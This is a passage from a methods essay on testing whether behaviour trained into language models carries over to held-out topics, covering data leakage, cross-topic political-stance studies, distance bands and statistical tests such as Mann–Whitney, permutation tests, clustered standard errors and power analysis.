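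These checks find overlap but don't show whether it helped the model. A researcher can test that by comparing the training effect on unseen items that have a close match in the training data with the effect on those that don't. The rough comparison of repeated and new survey waves in Suh and colleagues' data was one such check. Another method, which takes more computation, is to delete the close matches from the training data, train again, and measure how far the score on unseen items drops.

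All of this concerns the fine-tuning data. The model's pretraining data already included text about guns, taxes and religion, and Domingues and colleagues say they can't rule out that it also included their test questions.

### Gaps that researchers have measured

Older work found clear topic gaps, so leakage there was not bad enough to erase them. Besides finding the 11-point drop with classifiers on top of frozen models, Waldis and colleagues measured the gap on the same arguments after fully fine-tuning five of the models. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and use F1, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right.

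| Model | Familiar topics | Held-out topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 55.4 | 51.4 | 4.0 |
| BART | 69.8 | 61.9 | 7.9 |
| BERT | 67.2 | 56.6 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa | 68.9 | 55.5 | 13.4 |
| DeBERTa | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.2 |

The average gap is 10 points. DeBERTa was the best of the five models on familiar topics but third on held-out ones, so the choice of test changes which model looks best.

Full fine-tuning didn't cause this gap, which still averaged 13 points when the same five models were frozen. Fine-tuning raised scores by about 9 points on familiar topics and 12 on held-out ones. The frozen versions had learned from the training topics through the classifier, so this isn't a comparison with an untrained model, but it does show substantial carry-over to held-out topics despite the gap.

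Size didn't help either, at least in models of that period. Waldis and colleagues put classifiers on top of frozen models with 12 or 13 billion parameters. The gap on the same task was 22.6 points for Llama 2 and 23.6 for Pythia, but 15.7 for a version of Pythia whose original training data had duplicates removed. This may be because a model trained on the same texts many times relies more on their particular words, though Waldis and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

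Later work on models that write free text has found nearly the opposite problem, which is that fine-tuning on one topic can unintentionally change behaviour on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. They call the reach of such a shift across untrained topics its "breadth". Data on workplace policy and practical finance had a similar effect, and all of it had passed moderation checks.

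These findings are compatible with the older ones, because a model can have both the topic gap that Waldis and colleagues measured and the training effect on unseen topics that Graham and colleagues measured. But the newer results make it hard to treat economics and criminal justice as separate topics when the trained behaviour is a political slant.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. They compared the activity of individual neurons, the units that make up the network, and distinguished "general political neurons", which affect stances across many topics, from neurons tied to one topic. If they are right, relabelling political topics cannot make them fully independent, because training on any of them can change the general neurons.

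A model's answers on a topic can also change when the topic has no obvious link to the training data. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political beliefs changed considerably from the original model's, but they ended up mostly similar to each other, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. Associations between regions and politics should have made the two models diverge, so something common to both rounds of training seems a better explanation. A researcher who had trained only the coastal model could easily have missed this.

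### Relatedness as a matter of degree

It is probably more useful to ask how closely two topics are related than whether they are separate, and then to test whether the trained behaviour carries over less as the relation weakens.

Jo attempted this directly by experimenting with one survey topic at a time, using Llama-3.2 1B. To limit the effect of opinions changing over time, Jo used only surveys from 2016 to 2019, plus the COVID-19 questions from 2020. Only one combination of topics failed to improve. Jo singles out three combinations for the largest gains: from COVID-19 to trust in institutions, from politics to trust in institutions, and from technology to the culture surrounding technology.

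Jo concludes that carry-over depends on how correlated the topics are. This conclusion rests on three pairs that do look related, but Jo picked them out and explained them after seeing the results. Jo reports no significance test and no measure of relatedness fixed beforehand.

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning made the model's answers less extreme on every topic. Language models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, while the public is usually divided. A model that learned only to spread its probability over more answers would therefore get closer to the public's answers on almost every topic.

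Jo's own figures allow a partial test. A model gives each possible answer i a raw score z(i), and turns the scores into probabilities using a number called the temperature, τ:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / sum over all answers j of exp(z(j)/τ)

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. One of Jo's survey questions asks how much priority the government should give to education spending, and the public splits roughly 54%, 34%, 8% and 4% from "top priority" to "should not be done". If a model answers 90%, 8%, 1% and 1%, its Wasserstein distance from the public is about 0.49. Doubling the temperature changes its answers to about 66%, 20%, 7% and 7% and reduces the distance to 0.17, even though the model has learned nothing about education.

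In an earlier experiment, where Jo split the questions at random regardless of topic, the untrained model's average distance was 0.22. Using a single temperature for all questions cut it to 0.17, while fine-tuning cut it to 0.13 on new questions. So adjusting one number, which contains no information about any topic, produced 0.05 of the 0.09 improvement, a little over half. The share could differ in the cross-topic experiment, which used other questions and for which Jo reports no temperature comparison.

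Another of Jo's results supports the same conclusion. Jo gave the model from the random-split experiment a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, covering subjects such as law and medicine. On almost all of the 15 subjects shown, the model spread its probability more evenly across the options than before and got fewer answers right. These questions have correct answers, so there is no split in public opinion for the model to match. Jo suspects that training on lettered options made the model less sure about lettered options in general, which is roughly the rival explanation.

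Can it also account for the pattern among topics? Perhaps in part. Two of the three largest gains were on the same test topic, trust in institutions. If the untrained model was especially overconfident there, any training that evened out its answers would help most on that topic, whatever the training was about. To separate the two explanations, let g(i, j) be the gain on topic j after training on topic i, and calculate

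extra gain = g(i, j) − average gain from training on i − average gain on j + overall average gain

This removes the advantage of topics that are generally good to train on or generally easy to improve. If the related pairs still show the largest gains, relatedness contributes to them. Applying the best single temperature to the untrained model before any comparison would also remove the general effect. Both calculations need only results that an experiment like Jo's already produces.

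*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) gives better evidence that distance matters, because it sets out in advance test questions at different distances from the training data. One experiment trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a practical task that can reveal gender bias. The ideological shift weakened as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training data, but it still affected the practical task.

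A second experiment in the same work trained models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks did not change. How far a behaviour carries therefore depends on the kind of training as well as the distance between topics, and a result from training on conversations may not hold for training on documents.

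### When related topics do no harm

A good reply to much of this criticism is that most people who use a trained model will ask about topics that are also related to its training data. A pollster predicting answers to next month's survey, for example, will mostly ask about politics, health and the economy, as pollsters did last year. If the held-out topics are about as close to the training data as next month's questions will be, the test should keep that overlap, because removing it would make the test underestimate the model's accuracy on those questions.

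Holding out a random sample of topics can support a claim about expected performance on similar questions. It can't show that a model learned a general skill, because the model can score well without one if the held-out topics are related to the training topics. It is also unreliable when new questions are unlike the old ones. A model trained on surveys up to 2019 would have seen no questions about lockdowns, and its score on a random sample of 2019 topics would have been a poor guide to its performance on 2020 topics.

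Reporting results by distance from training serves both purposes:

1. Choose a measure of distance before looking at any scores. Nearest-neighbour similarity is the obvious one. Graham and colleagues suggest another possibility, since they found that showing the original model a few training examples in its prompt indicates the direction in which fine-tuning will move it. Topics that hardly move under such prompting could count as distant.
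2. Sort whole topics into bands, keeping new items on seen topics as the nearest band. Sorting single questions would split a topic between bands.
3. Give the scores before and after training for every band, with the number of topics and items. With 100 independent items and a rate near 50%, the sampling error is already about ten points either way.
4. Estimate how the questions in actual use would divide among the bands, and weight the scores to match.

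Here is an invented example, with the same number of items for each topic:

| Distance from training | Topics | Untrained | Trained | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items on seen topics | 40 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Unseen, near | 12 | 20% | 58% | 38 points |
| Unseen, middle | 6 | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Unseen, far | 2 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The average over all 20 unseen topics is 52.7%, only about 7 points below the seen topics, and many people would call that similar. But most of the unseen topics are near ones. If w(k) is the share of real questions that fall in band k, and T(k) is the trained model's score there, then

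expected score = sum over bands of w(k) × T(k)

For someone whose questions are 20% near, 30% middle and 50% far, the expected score is 43.5%. Half of those questions are far, but the test covered only two far topics, so adding far topics would improve the estimate much more than adding questions on near ones.

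## Which statistical tests are used, and what each one tests

With only two far topics, as in that last example, the result depends heavily on which two the researcher chose. A statistical test can account for this kind of luck, but what "no difference" means depends on the test. It can mean that two rates are equal, that two averages are equal, that neither group tends to outscore the other, or that two sets of scores have the same distribution. The same data can show no difference in one sense and a clear difference in another.

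Six tests cover most cases. Several of the examples below use the same invented scores, each of which is the percentage of responses on one topic that show the trained behaviour:

- seen topics: 72, 65 and 80;
- unseen topics: 60, 70 and 75.

The seen topics average 72.3 and the unseen topics 68.3, so the topic gap is 4 points.

### Rates and averages

The two-proportion test suits yes-or-no results, such as whether a response shows the behaviour. Its null hypothesis is that the true rate is the same on seen and unseen topics. If r is the rate in each group, or in both groups together where it stands alone, and n is the number of items, then

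z = [r(seen) − r(unseen)] / √( r(1 − r) × [1/n(seen) + 1/n(unseen)] )

The denominator of this formula is the standard error, which is how far sampling alone would typically shift the gap. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05. For the earlier example of 60% and 55% on 300 items each, the standard error is 4.04 points, so z is 5/4.04 = 1.24 and the p-value is about 0.21.

Readers can run a rough version of this test on a paper that gives only scores and confidence intervals. Dividing the width of a score's 95% interval by 3.92 gives its standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Bakker and colleagues' average statements won 78% of comparisons on seen topics and 76% on unseen ones, and the p-value for that difference, calculated from their intervals, is about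 0.27. Their best statements won 65% and 59.5%, which gives a p-value of about 0.04, but the published figures are rounded, so the true value could be above or below 0.05.

Welch's t-test compares averages. It suits results on a numerical scale, such as a Wasserstein distance for each question or one score for each topic. The null hypothesis is that the true means are equal, and the calculation is

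t = [mean(seen) − mean(unseen)] / √(a + b)

where a is the variance of the seen scores divided by the number of them, and b is the same for the unseen scores. The two groups can have different spreads, which is useful because a behaviour may well be less steady on new topics. The p-value comes from a t distribution with

(a + b)² / ( a²/[n(seen) − 1] + b²/[n(unseen) − 1] )

degrees of freedom, a figure that reflects how much data there was for estimating the spreads. For the six topic scores, t is 4/6.18 = 0.65 with 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.55. With so few topics, this p-value is accurate only if topic scores roughly follow a bell curve, which six numbers can't confirm.

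### Ranks and whole distributions

The Mann–Whitney U test uses only the order of the scores. To calculate U, pair every seen topic with every unseen topic and count the pairs in which the seen topic scored higher:

| Seen topic | Against 60 | Against 70 | Against 75 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | higher | higher | lower | 2 |
| 65 | higher | lower | lower | 1 |
| 80 | higher | higher | higher | 3 |

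U is therefore 6 out of a possible 9. If the seen and unseen labels made no difference, each of the 20 ways to choose three "seen" scores from the six would be equally likely. Seven of them give a U of 6 or more, and another seven give a U of 3 or less, which is equally far from the middle. The exact two-sided p-value is 14/20 = 0.70.

The null hypothesis of the Mann–Whitney test is that both groups have the same distribution. In practice, the test mostly detects whether a randomly chosen seen topic is more likely than not to outscore a randomly chosen unseen one. Here, the estimated probability that it does is 6/9, or 67%. The test compares medians only if the two distributions have the same shape, though researchers often describe it as a test of medians.

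Because the test ignores the size of differences, it can miss a very low score on one topic. Suppose ten seen topics all score about 60, while nine unseen topics score about 62 and one scores 10. The unseen topics average about 56.8, lower than the seen topics, yet the unseen topic scores higher in 90% of the pairs. This could easily happen, since Dietz and colleagues' reviewers handled most new kinds of fault well but were very poor at spotting made-up statistics.

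The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every possible score x, let F(x) be the share of topics scoring x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two groups at any score:

D = the largest value of |F(x) for seen topics − F(x) for unseen topics|

The null hypothesis is that both sets of scores come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025), which uses the test to detect when someone has modified a language model, notes that the test is sensitive to differences in mean, spread or shape. For the six topic scores, D is 1/3, the smallest value possible with three different scores on each side, so the p-value is 1.

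The three tests can give different results on the same data. Suppose 20 seen topics all score between 55 and 65 and average 60. Of 20 unseen topics, ten score about 90 and ten about 30, so they also average 60. Welch's test finds no difference because the means are equal. Mann–Whitney finds none because every seen topic scores higher than ten unseen topics and lower than the other ten. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does detect a difference, with D = 0.5 and p = 0.012. Someone who ran only the first two tests might conclude that the behaviour carried over, even though it had collapsed on half of the unseen topics.

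Some researchers report both rank and distribution tests. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) adds Kolmogorov–Smirnov to Mann–Whitney to cover "shape as well as ordering". However, Kolmogorov–Smirnov is usually worse than Mann–Whitney at detecting a plain shift in the average.

A low p-value from a Mann–Whitney or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't mean that the difference is large. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help choose 900 Reddit comments for labelling. To check whether this had made the comments unusually easy to classify, they compared a classifier's confidence on them with its confidence on 900 random comments. The p-value was 0.004 with Mann–Whitney and 0.016 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov. But average confidence was 0.62 for the chosen comments and 0.60 for the random ones, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which Lee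 and colleagues reasonably treat as negligible.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test builds its own picture of what chance would produce:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the mean of the seen topics minus the mean of the unseen topics.
2. Shuffle the "seen" and "unseen" labels among the topics, keeping the same number of each.
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

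With B shuffles, the usual formula is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + B)

*The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent social roles, uses this formula with 20,000 shuffles. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can never be zero. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) compared the groups it found in a model's internal activity with 200 random groupings. None of the random groupings did as well, which gave a p-value of 1/201, the lowest possible with 200 groupings.

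With six topic scores, all 20 arrangements can be listed, so random shuffling is unnecessary. In 12 of them, the means differ by at least 4 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.60.

A permutation test's null hypothesis is that the "trained" and "held-out" labels are interchangeable. The test works with any statistic, so it is useful for scores with no convenient formula, but the choice of statistic determines which departures from the null it is likely to detect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to match human judgements on ten deliberation topics, measured by rank correlation. On two new topics, the correlations were between 2 and 30 times smaller. Neither the two-proportion test nor Welch's test applies directly to a single correlation for each group. A permutation test could compare the average correlation on the ten trained topics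 with the average on the two new ones. There are 66 ways to pick two topics out of twelve, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/66, or about 0.015.

The result of a permutation test also depends on which units the researcher shuffles. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) split grammar examples by whether the model had been exposed to them in its training text, and measured how much later in training the model reached 80% accuracy on the unexposed ones. To test whether this delay could be due to chance, it reassigned individual examples to the two groups 1,000 times and remeasured the delay each time. For held-out topics, the equivalent is to reassign whole topics, because shuffling single questions would break up the topics and treat every question as independent evidence.

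Each shuffle also has to repeat any step of the analysis that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* shuffled its data in four ways, and the evidence for its ordering of roles looked stronger when it kept the original measurement scale fixed than when it rebuilt the scale each time. The scale came from the same labelled roles, so keeping it fixed left out the effect of using those roles to build it.

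### Paired results

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test requires paired scores, such as scores on the same topics before and after training. It can therefore show whether training affected scores on unseen topics. It doesn't normally test the difference between seen and unseen topics, because nothing links a particular seen topic to a particular unseen one.

Suppose the scores on five unseen topics change by +12, +7, −3, +9 and +5 points after training. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these changes by size, ignoring the sign, so 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 get ranks 1 to 5. The only fall has rank 1, so the ranks of the falls add up to 1 and the ranks of the rises to 14. The null hypothesis is that changes are symmetric around zero, which would make all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of plus and minus signs equally likely. The ranks of the falls add up to 1 or less in two combinations, and the ranks of the rises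 do in another two, so the two-sided p-value is 4/32 = 0.125.

Pairing removes differences in difficulty between topics, since a hard topic is hard both times. In Miller's formula, the standard error of a paired difference is

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation )

If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, which seems to be a slip.)

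*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon test and a paired t-test to compare the factual accuracy of different models on the same topics. It includes a topic only if every model in the comparison produced a response that could be scored. For the comparison of models fine-tuned with different levels of privacy protection, this leaves 221 of 222 science topics and 118 of 124 AI topics. The paper also runs tests on all the individual responses, whatever their topic.

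### Too few topics for significance

The Mann–Whitney test gives its lowest p-value when every seen topic outscores every unseen topic, or the reverse. With three topics on each side, these are two of the 20 possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. Even scores of 95, 96 and 97 against 1, 2 and 3 would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

Lee and colleagues ran into the same limit when they compared small fine-tuned classifiers with general-purpose models at recognising whether a Reddit comment expresses belief in a false claim or corrects it. They divided the 900 comments into five parts, called folds, and tested each classifier on one fold after training it on the other four, repeating this for every fold. This gave five paired scores for each comparison. One fine-tuned classifier, RoBERTa, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on every fold, by an average of 0.123 on a scale from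 0 to 1. The Wilcoxon p-value was still 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs, so none of their 17 comparisons could have been significant, however large the difference.

They point this out themselves and add a permutation test on all 900 comments. The test swaps the two models' predictions on randomly chosen comments and recalculates the difference, repeating this 10,000 times. For the same comparison, it gave a p-value below 0.001.

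The table shows the lowest two-sided p-value that some small designs allow.

| Test and number of topics | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney, 3 seen and 3 unseen | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Mann–Whitney, 4 seen and 4 unseen | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| Mann–Whitney, 5 seen and 5 unseen | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| Wilcoxon, 5 pairs | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| Wilcoxon, 6 pairs | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| Permutation, 3 seen and 1 unseen | 1/4 = 0.25 |

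Adding shuffles to a permutation test doesn't remove this limit, because ten thousand random shuffles of six topics, three seen and three unseen, only repeat the same 20 arrangements. With one unseen topic, a researcher would need at least 19 seen topics for the p-value to reach 0.05.

The lowest possible p-value shrinks quickly as the number of observations grows. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reports a p-value of 1.98 × 10⁻²⁹ for two sets of 50 outputs that didn't overlap at all. This is 2 divided by the number of ways to split 100 outputs into two groups of 50. Such a small p-value is meaningful only if each of the 100 outputs counts as independent evidence.

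### What counts as one observation

If each of the six topic scores above comes from 100 questions, the seen topics have 217 successes out of 300 and the unseen topics have 205 out of 300. A two-proportion test on the questions gives a p-value of 0.28. If each topic had 1,000 questions and the percentages stayed the same, the p-value would be 0.0007. The tests on topic scores would give the same results as before, because each group would still have only three topics, with the same scores.

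Both calculations can be correct, but they support different claims. The test on questions shows that this model scores higher on these three seen topics than on these three unseen ones. The tests on topic scores are about seen and unseen topics in general, and asking more questions about the same six topics adds little evidence about that.

The two calculations differ because questions on one topic tend to get similar results. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the political positions of 43 language models with those of American legislators, judges and voters, and found that a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. After a model has answered a few questions about one issue, another question about it adds less information than a question about a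 new issue. Accuracy also varies by topic. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels designed for each topic, it scored 0.65 on comments about the environment and 0.52 on comments about health.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between topics. If each topic has m questions, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be with independent questions by a factor called the design effect:

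design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If there are 5 topics with 40 questions each and ρ is 0.1, meaning that only a tenth of the variation lies between topics, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 200 questions then provide as much information as 200/4.9, or about 41, independent ones.

Adding more questions on the same 5 topics hardly helps. With 400 questions per topic, the 2,000 questions would be equivalent to about 49 independent ones, and the limit is 5/0.1 = 50 however many are added. Keeping the original total of 200 questions but spreading them over 50 topics, with 4 on each, would be equivalent to about 154 independent questions.

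The loss is greater when topics differ in size. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* has a test set of 511 texts on unknown topics: 260 on pandemics, 188 on urine and 63 on climate change. For uneven groups, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared topic sizes divided by the total, which is about 209 here. If ρ were 0.1, the 511 texts would carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. The real ρ could be lower, and three topics are too few to estimate it well, but the texts are still much weaker evidence about new topics than 511 independent texts would be.

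Something similar probably applies to Bakker and colleagues, whose 302 unseen questions came from 14 topics. With a ρ of 0.1 and topics of equal size, those questions would give about as much information as 99 independent ones. Their 300 new questions on seen topics would be equivalent to about 247 if they were spread evenly over the other 96 clusters. In the earlier example of a 5-point gap with 300 questions on each side, the 95% interval ran from −3 to +13 points. With 247 and 99 effective questions, it would run from about −6.5 to +16.5.

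Researchers often ask a model the same question several times because its answers vary. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and treating the averages as the data, rather than pooling all the answers as if they came from separate questions. Repetition still helps because it removes some of the randomness in each score. In his example with yes-or-no scores and questions of widely varying difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

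### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. His examples are reading tests with several questions about one passage, but the method works just as well for topics. If s(i, c) is the score on question i in group c, s̄ is the overall average, and n is the number of questions, then

clustered SE = √( ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of [s(i, c) − s̄] × [s(j, c) − s̄] )

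The sum covers every pair of different questions i and j from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to be above or below average together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

An easier way to get nearly the same answer is to sum the deviations from the overall average within each topic, square each sum, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of questions. Suppose a trained model scores 80%, 65%, 55%, 45% and 30% on five unseen topics with 40 questions each, averaging 55%. The sums for the five topics are +10, +4, 0, −4 and −10 questions, and their squares add up to 232. The clustered standard error is therefore √232/200, or 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary standard error.

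The correction can be just as large with real data. Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.46. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, so it is worth calculating.

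The comparison of seen with unseen topics uses a clustered standard error for each group, combined with the square-root formula for separately measured scores. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few topics, so with five topics it is safer to treat the five topic scores as five observations. For the example above, this gives a standard error of 8.5 points and a 95% interval of nearly 24 points either way. Treating the 200 questions as independent would give an interval of about 7 points either way.

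### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model includes the differences between topics in the analysis. For yes-or-no results from a trained model, where i is a question and j is its topic, the simplest version is

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × seen(j) + u(j)

Here seen(j) is 1 for a seen topic and 0 for an unseen one, so β₁ is the gap between seen and unseen topics in log-odds. The term u(j) is topic j's tendency to score high or low. The model treats these tendencies as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ estimated from the data. If an average unseen topic scores 55% and σ is 0.6, unseen topics one standard deviation above and below average score about 69% and 40%.

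The null hypothesis is that β₁ is zero. The test compares the estimated β₁ with a standard error that allows for differences between topics, so with few topics the standard error stays large no matter how many questions there are.

Treating topics as random matters when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about topics beyond those tested. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Experimenters at the time would show people a few dozen words, allow for differences between people but not between words, and draw conclusions about language in general. Clark pointed out that such an analysis supports conclusions only about those words. He proposed a different calculation, but mixed-effects models are now a common way to deal with the problem.

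To test the difference in training effects, researchers need results from the untrained model as well:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × seen(j) + β₂ × trained + β₃ × seen(j) × trained + u(j) + v(j) × trained + w(i)

In this version, "trained" is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the untrained one. The training effect is β₂ on unseen topics and β₂ + β₃ on seen topics, so β₃ is the difference between them. w(i) is the difficulty of question i, which both models answered, and v(j) lets the training effect vary between topics within the same group. Omitting v(j) makes the statistical model easier to fit, but ordinary variation between topics may then look like an effect of holding them out.

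These models need a reasonable number of topics. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people judging a language model's answers, planned in advance to include a random effect for topic. The fit was singular for that term, which usually means that the estimated variation between topics is zero. The topics may truly have differed very little, but small samples often give this result even when real differences exist. The fitted model then behaves almost as if every question were independent, so its standard error may be too small.

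### Variation between training runs

All of these methods can allow for chance in the choice of topics and questions, but fine-tuning also involves chance. For instance, the order of the examples is usually random, and so are the starting values of any added weights. A second run on the same data could therefore have a different topic gap, so testing one run supports claims about that run only, however many topics the test includes. The tie at 96.0% between Dietz and colleagues' two reviewers came from one run of each.

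Lee and colleagues' results suggest how much copies of the same trained model can vary. They fine-tuned five copies each of two classifiers, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, training each copy on a different four fifths of the comments. RoBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five test sets, compared with at most 0.04 for the seven models they didn't fine-tune. Differences between the five trained copies therefore probably explain part of RoBERTa's variation, although DistilBERT's standard deviation was only 0.03.

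To support a claim about a training method, researchers can repeat the training several times, calculate the topic gap for each run, and test whether the average gap differs from zero. The Wilcoxon test needs at least six runs. If every run holds out the same topics, the result still depends on those topics.

### Published tests of seen against unseen topics

Formal tests of this comparison seem to be rare, and most of the studies described earlier simply compared scores.

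One recent exception is *PRISM-X* (2026), in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that people had given to chatbot answers two years earlier. They then invited 530 of those people back to try the resulting models. One model had learned from everyone's ratings together, and another had also learned each person's preferences. Participants talked to these two models, the original Llama and a fourth model without knowing which was which.

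Each participant had conversations in four domains. Three came from the original data: a subject of their choice, their values, and something controversial. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new.

| | *PRISM-X* |
|---|---|
| Tests | Conditional logit for choices and rankings; linear mixed-effects model for ratings |
| What the tests compared | Whether the advantage over the original model differed between domains, or between seen and unseen domains |
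| Unit | One participant's judgement of the models in one domain, with a random effect for each participant in the ratings model |
| Sample | 530 people and 8,473 conversations, with three seen domains and one unseen |
| p-values | Described as non-significant for every measure of preference |
| Conclusion | The advantage generalises to all domains, including the unseen one |

This tests whether the training effect differs between domains. Comparing raw scores across domains could have hidden a loss on the unseen domain, because participants rated conversations about emotional wellbeing 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than conversations on a subject of their choice, after allowing for the model. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by comparing each fine-tuned model with the original in the same domain.

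The analysis allows for differences between participants, but it couldn't allow for random differences between domains, because only one domain, emotional wellbeing, was unseen. The data therefore can't separate the effect of being unseen from the effect of whatever is peculiar to conversations about feelings. With 530 participants, the result for emotional wellbeing is fairly precise, but it provides little evidence about other new subjects. Some conversations about feelings may also have been in the training data, because people in the original study could talk about anything they liked in one of the domains.

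Even for emotional wellbeing, the test could have missed a loss of a third or more of the personalised model's advantage on unseen domains. That model scored 5.8 points higher than the original on average. A rough calculation from the variance that Kirk and colleagues publish gives a 95% interval of about 3 points either way for the difference between seen and unseen domains.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also reports cross-topic tests with no significant result, although it doesn't involve fine-tuning for a behaviour. It examines whether language models represent an emotion separately from a story's subject. For example, the researchers used permutation tests to check whether stories about grief over a death, a ruined career or a breakup were more alike inside the model than grief and rage stories on related subjects. The 48 tests covered eight emotions in six models, with four stories for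 each topic.

With 48 tests, about two would fall below 0.05 by chance. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank from the smallest, then lowers any result that exceeds the result for a larger p-value. The two lowest p-values were 0.004 and 0.006, both for grief. The calculation gives 0.192 for the first and 0.144 for the second, so the first is lowered to 0.144. None of the 48 tests was significant after the correction.

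Kirk and colleagues took their non-significant results as a sign that the advantage of fine-tuning generalises. *Whether, Not Which* says that non-significant results were to be expected whether or not the effect was real, because most of its tests had an estimated chance of only 20% to 40% of detecting effects of the size observed.

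## The view that a non-significant difference is not evidence of sameness

Most of the tests in *Whether, Not Which* are so weak that they would probably show no significant difference between trained and left-out topics even if the behaviour had only partly carried over. A null result from one of them is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour is the same on both.

The best-known statement of this argument comes from medicine. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had only failed to find a significant difference. One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed, no higher than the chance of a false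 alarm if there were no difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

The mistake is also common outside medicine. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim solely on a non-significant result.

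### How large a gap a test can miss

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought the argument to research on language models. They use the term "minimum detectable effect" for the smallest difference that a test has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%. For two rates near r, measured on n independent questions each, it is roughly

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2r(1 − r) / n )

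The 0.84 raises the chance of passing the 1.96 cut-off from 50% to 80%.

Suppose a trained model scores about 70%, and the researchers ask 200 questions on seen topics and 200 on unseen ones. If every question is independent, the smallest detectable gap is about 13 points. The gap rises to about 28 points if each side's questions come from 5 topics and carry only as much information as 41 independent ones, as in the earlier example of the design effect. Having few topics raises it further, because the researchers also have to estimate how much topics vary. A t-test on five topic scores a side has a cut-off of 2.31 instead of 1.96, which brings the smallest detectable gap to about 32 points.

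This table shows how often the 200-question test would give a null result for several true gaps, ignoring the extra penalty for few topics.

| True gap | If the questions are independent | If they count as 41 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 5 points | 81% | 92% |
| 10 points | 41% | 83% |
| 20 points | 1% | 49% |

With 41 effective questions, the chance of a non-significant result is 95% if there is no gap and 83% if the gap is 10 points. Such a result is therefore very weak evidence for no gap over a 10-point gap, since it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.14. With 200 independent questions, the factor would be about 2.3.

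Formulas like this don't cover every design. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which works with any test. For held-out topics, it would go like this:

1. Choose a true gap, the number of topics and questions, and how much topics vary.
2. Generate invented results from those assumptions, giving each topic its own tendency to score high or low.
3. Run the planned test on them.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the test finds a significant gap in the right direction.

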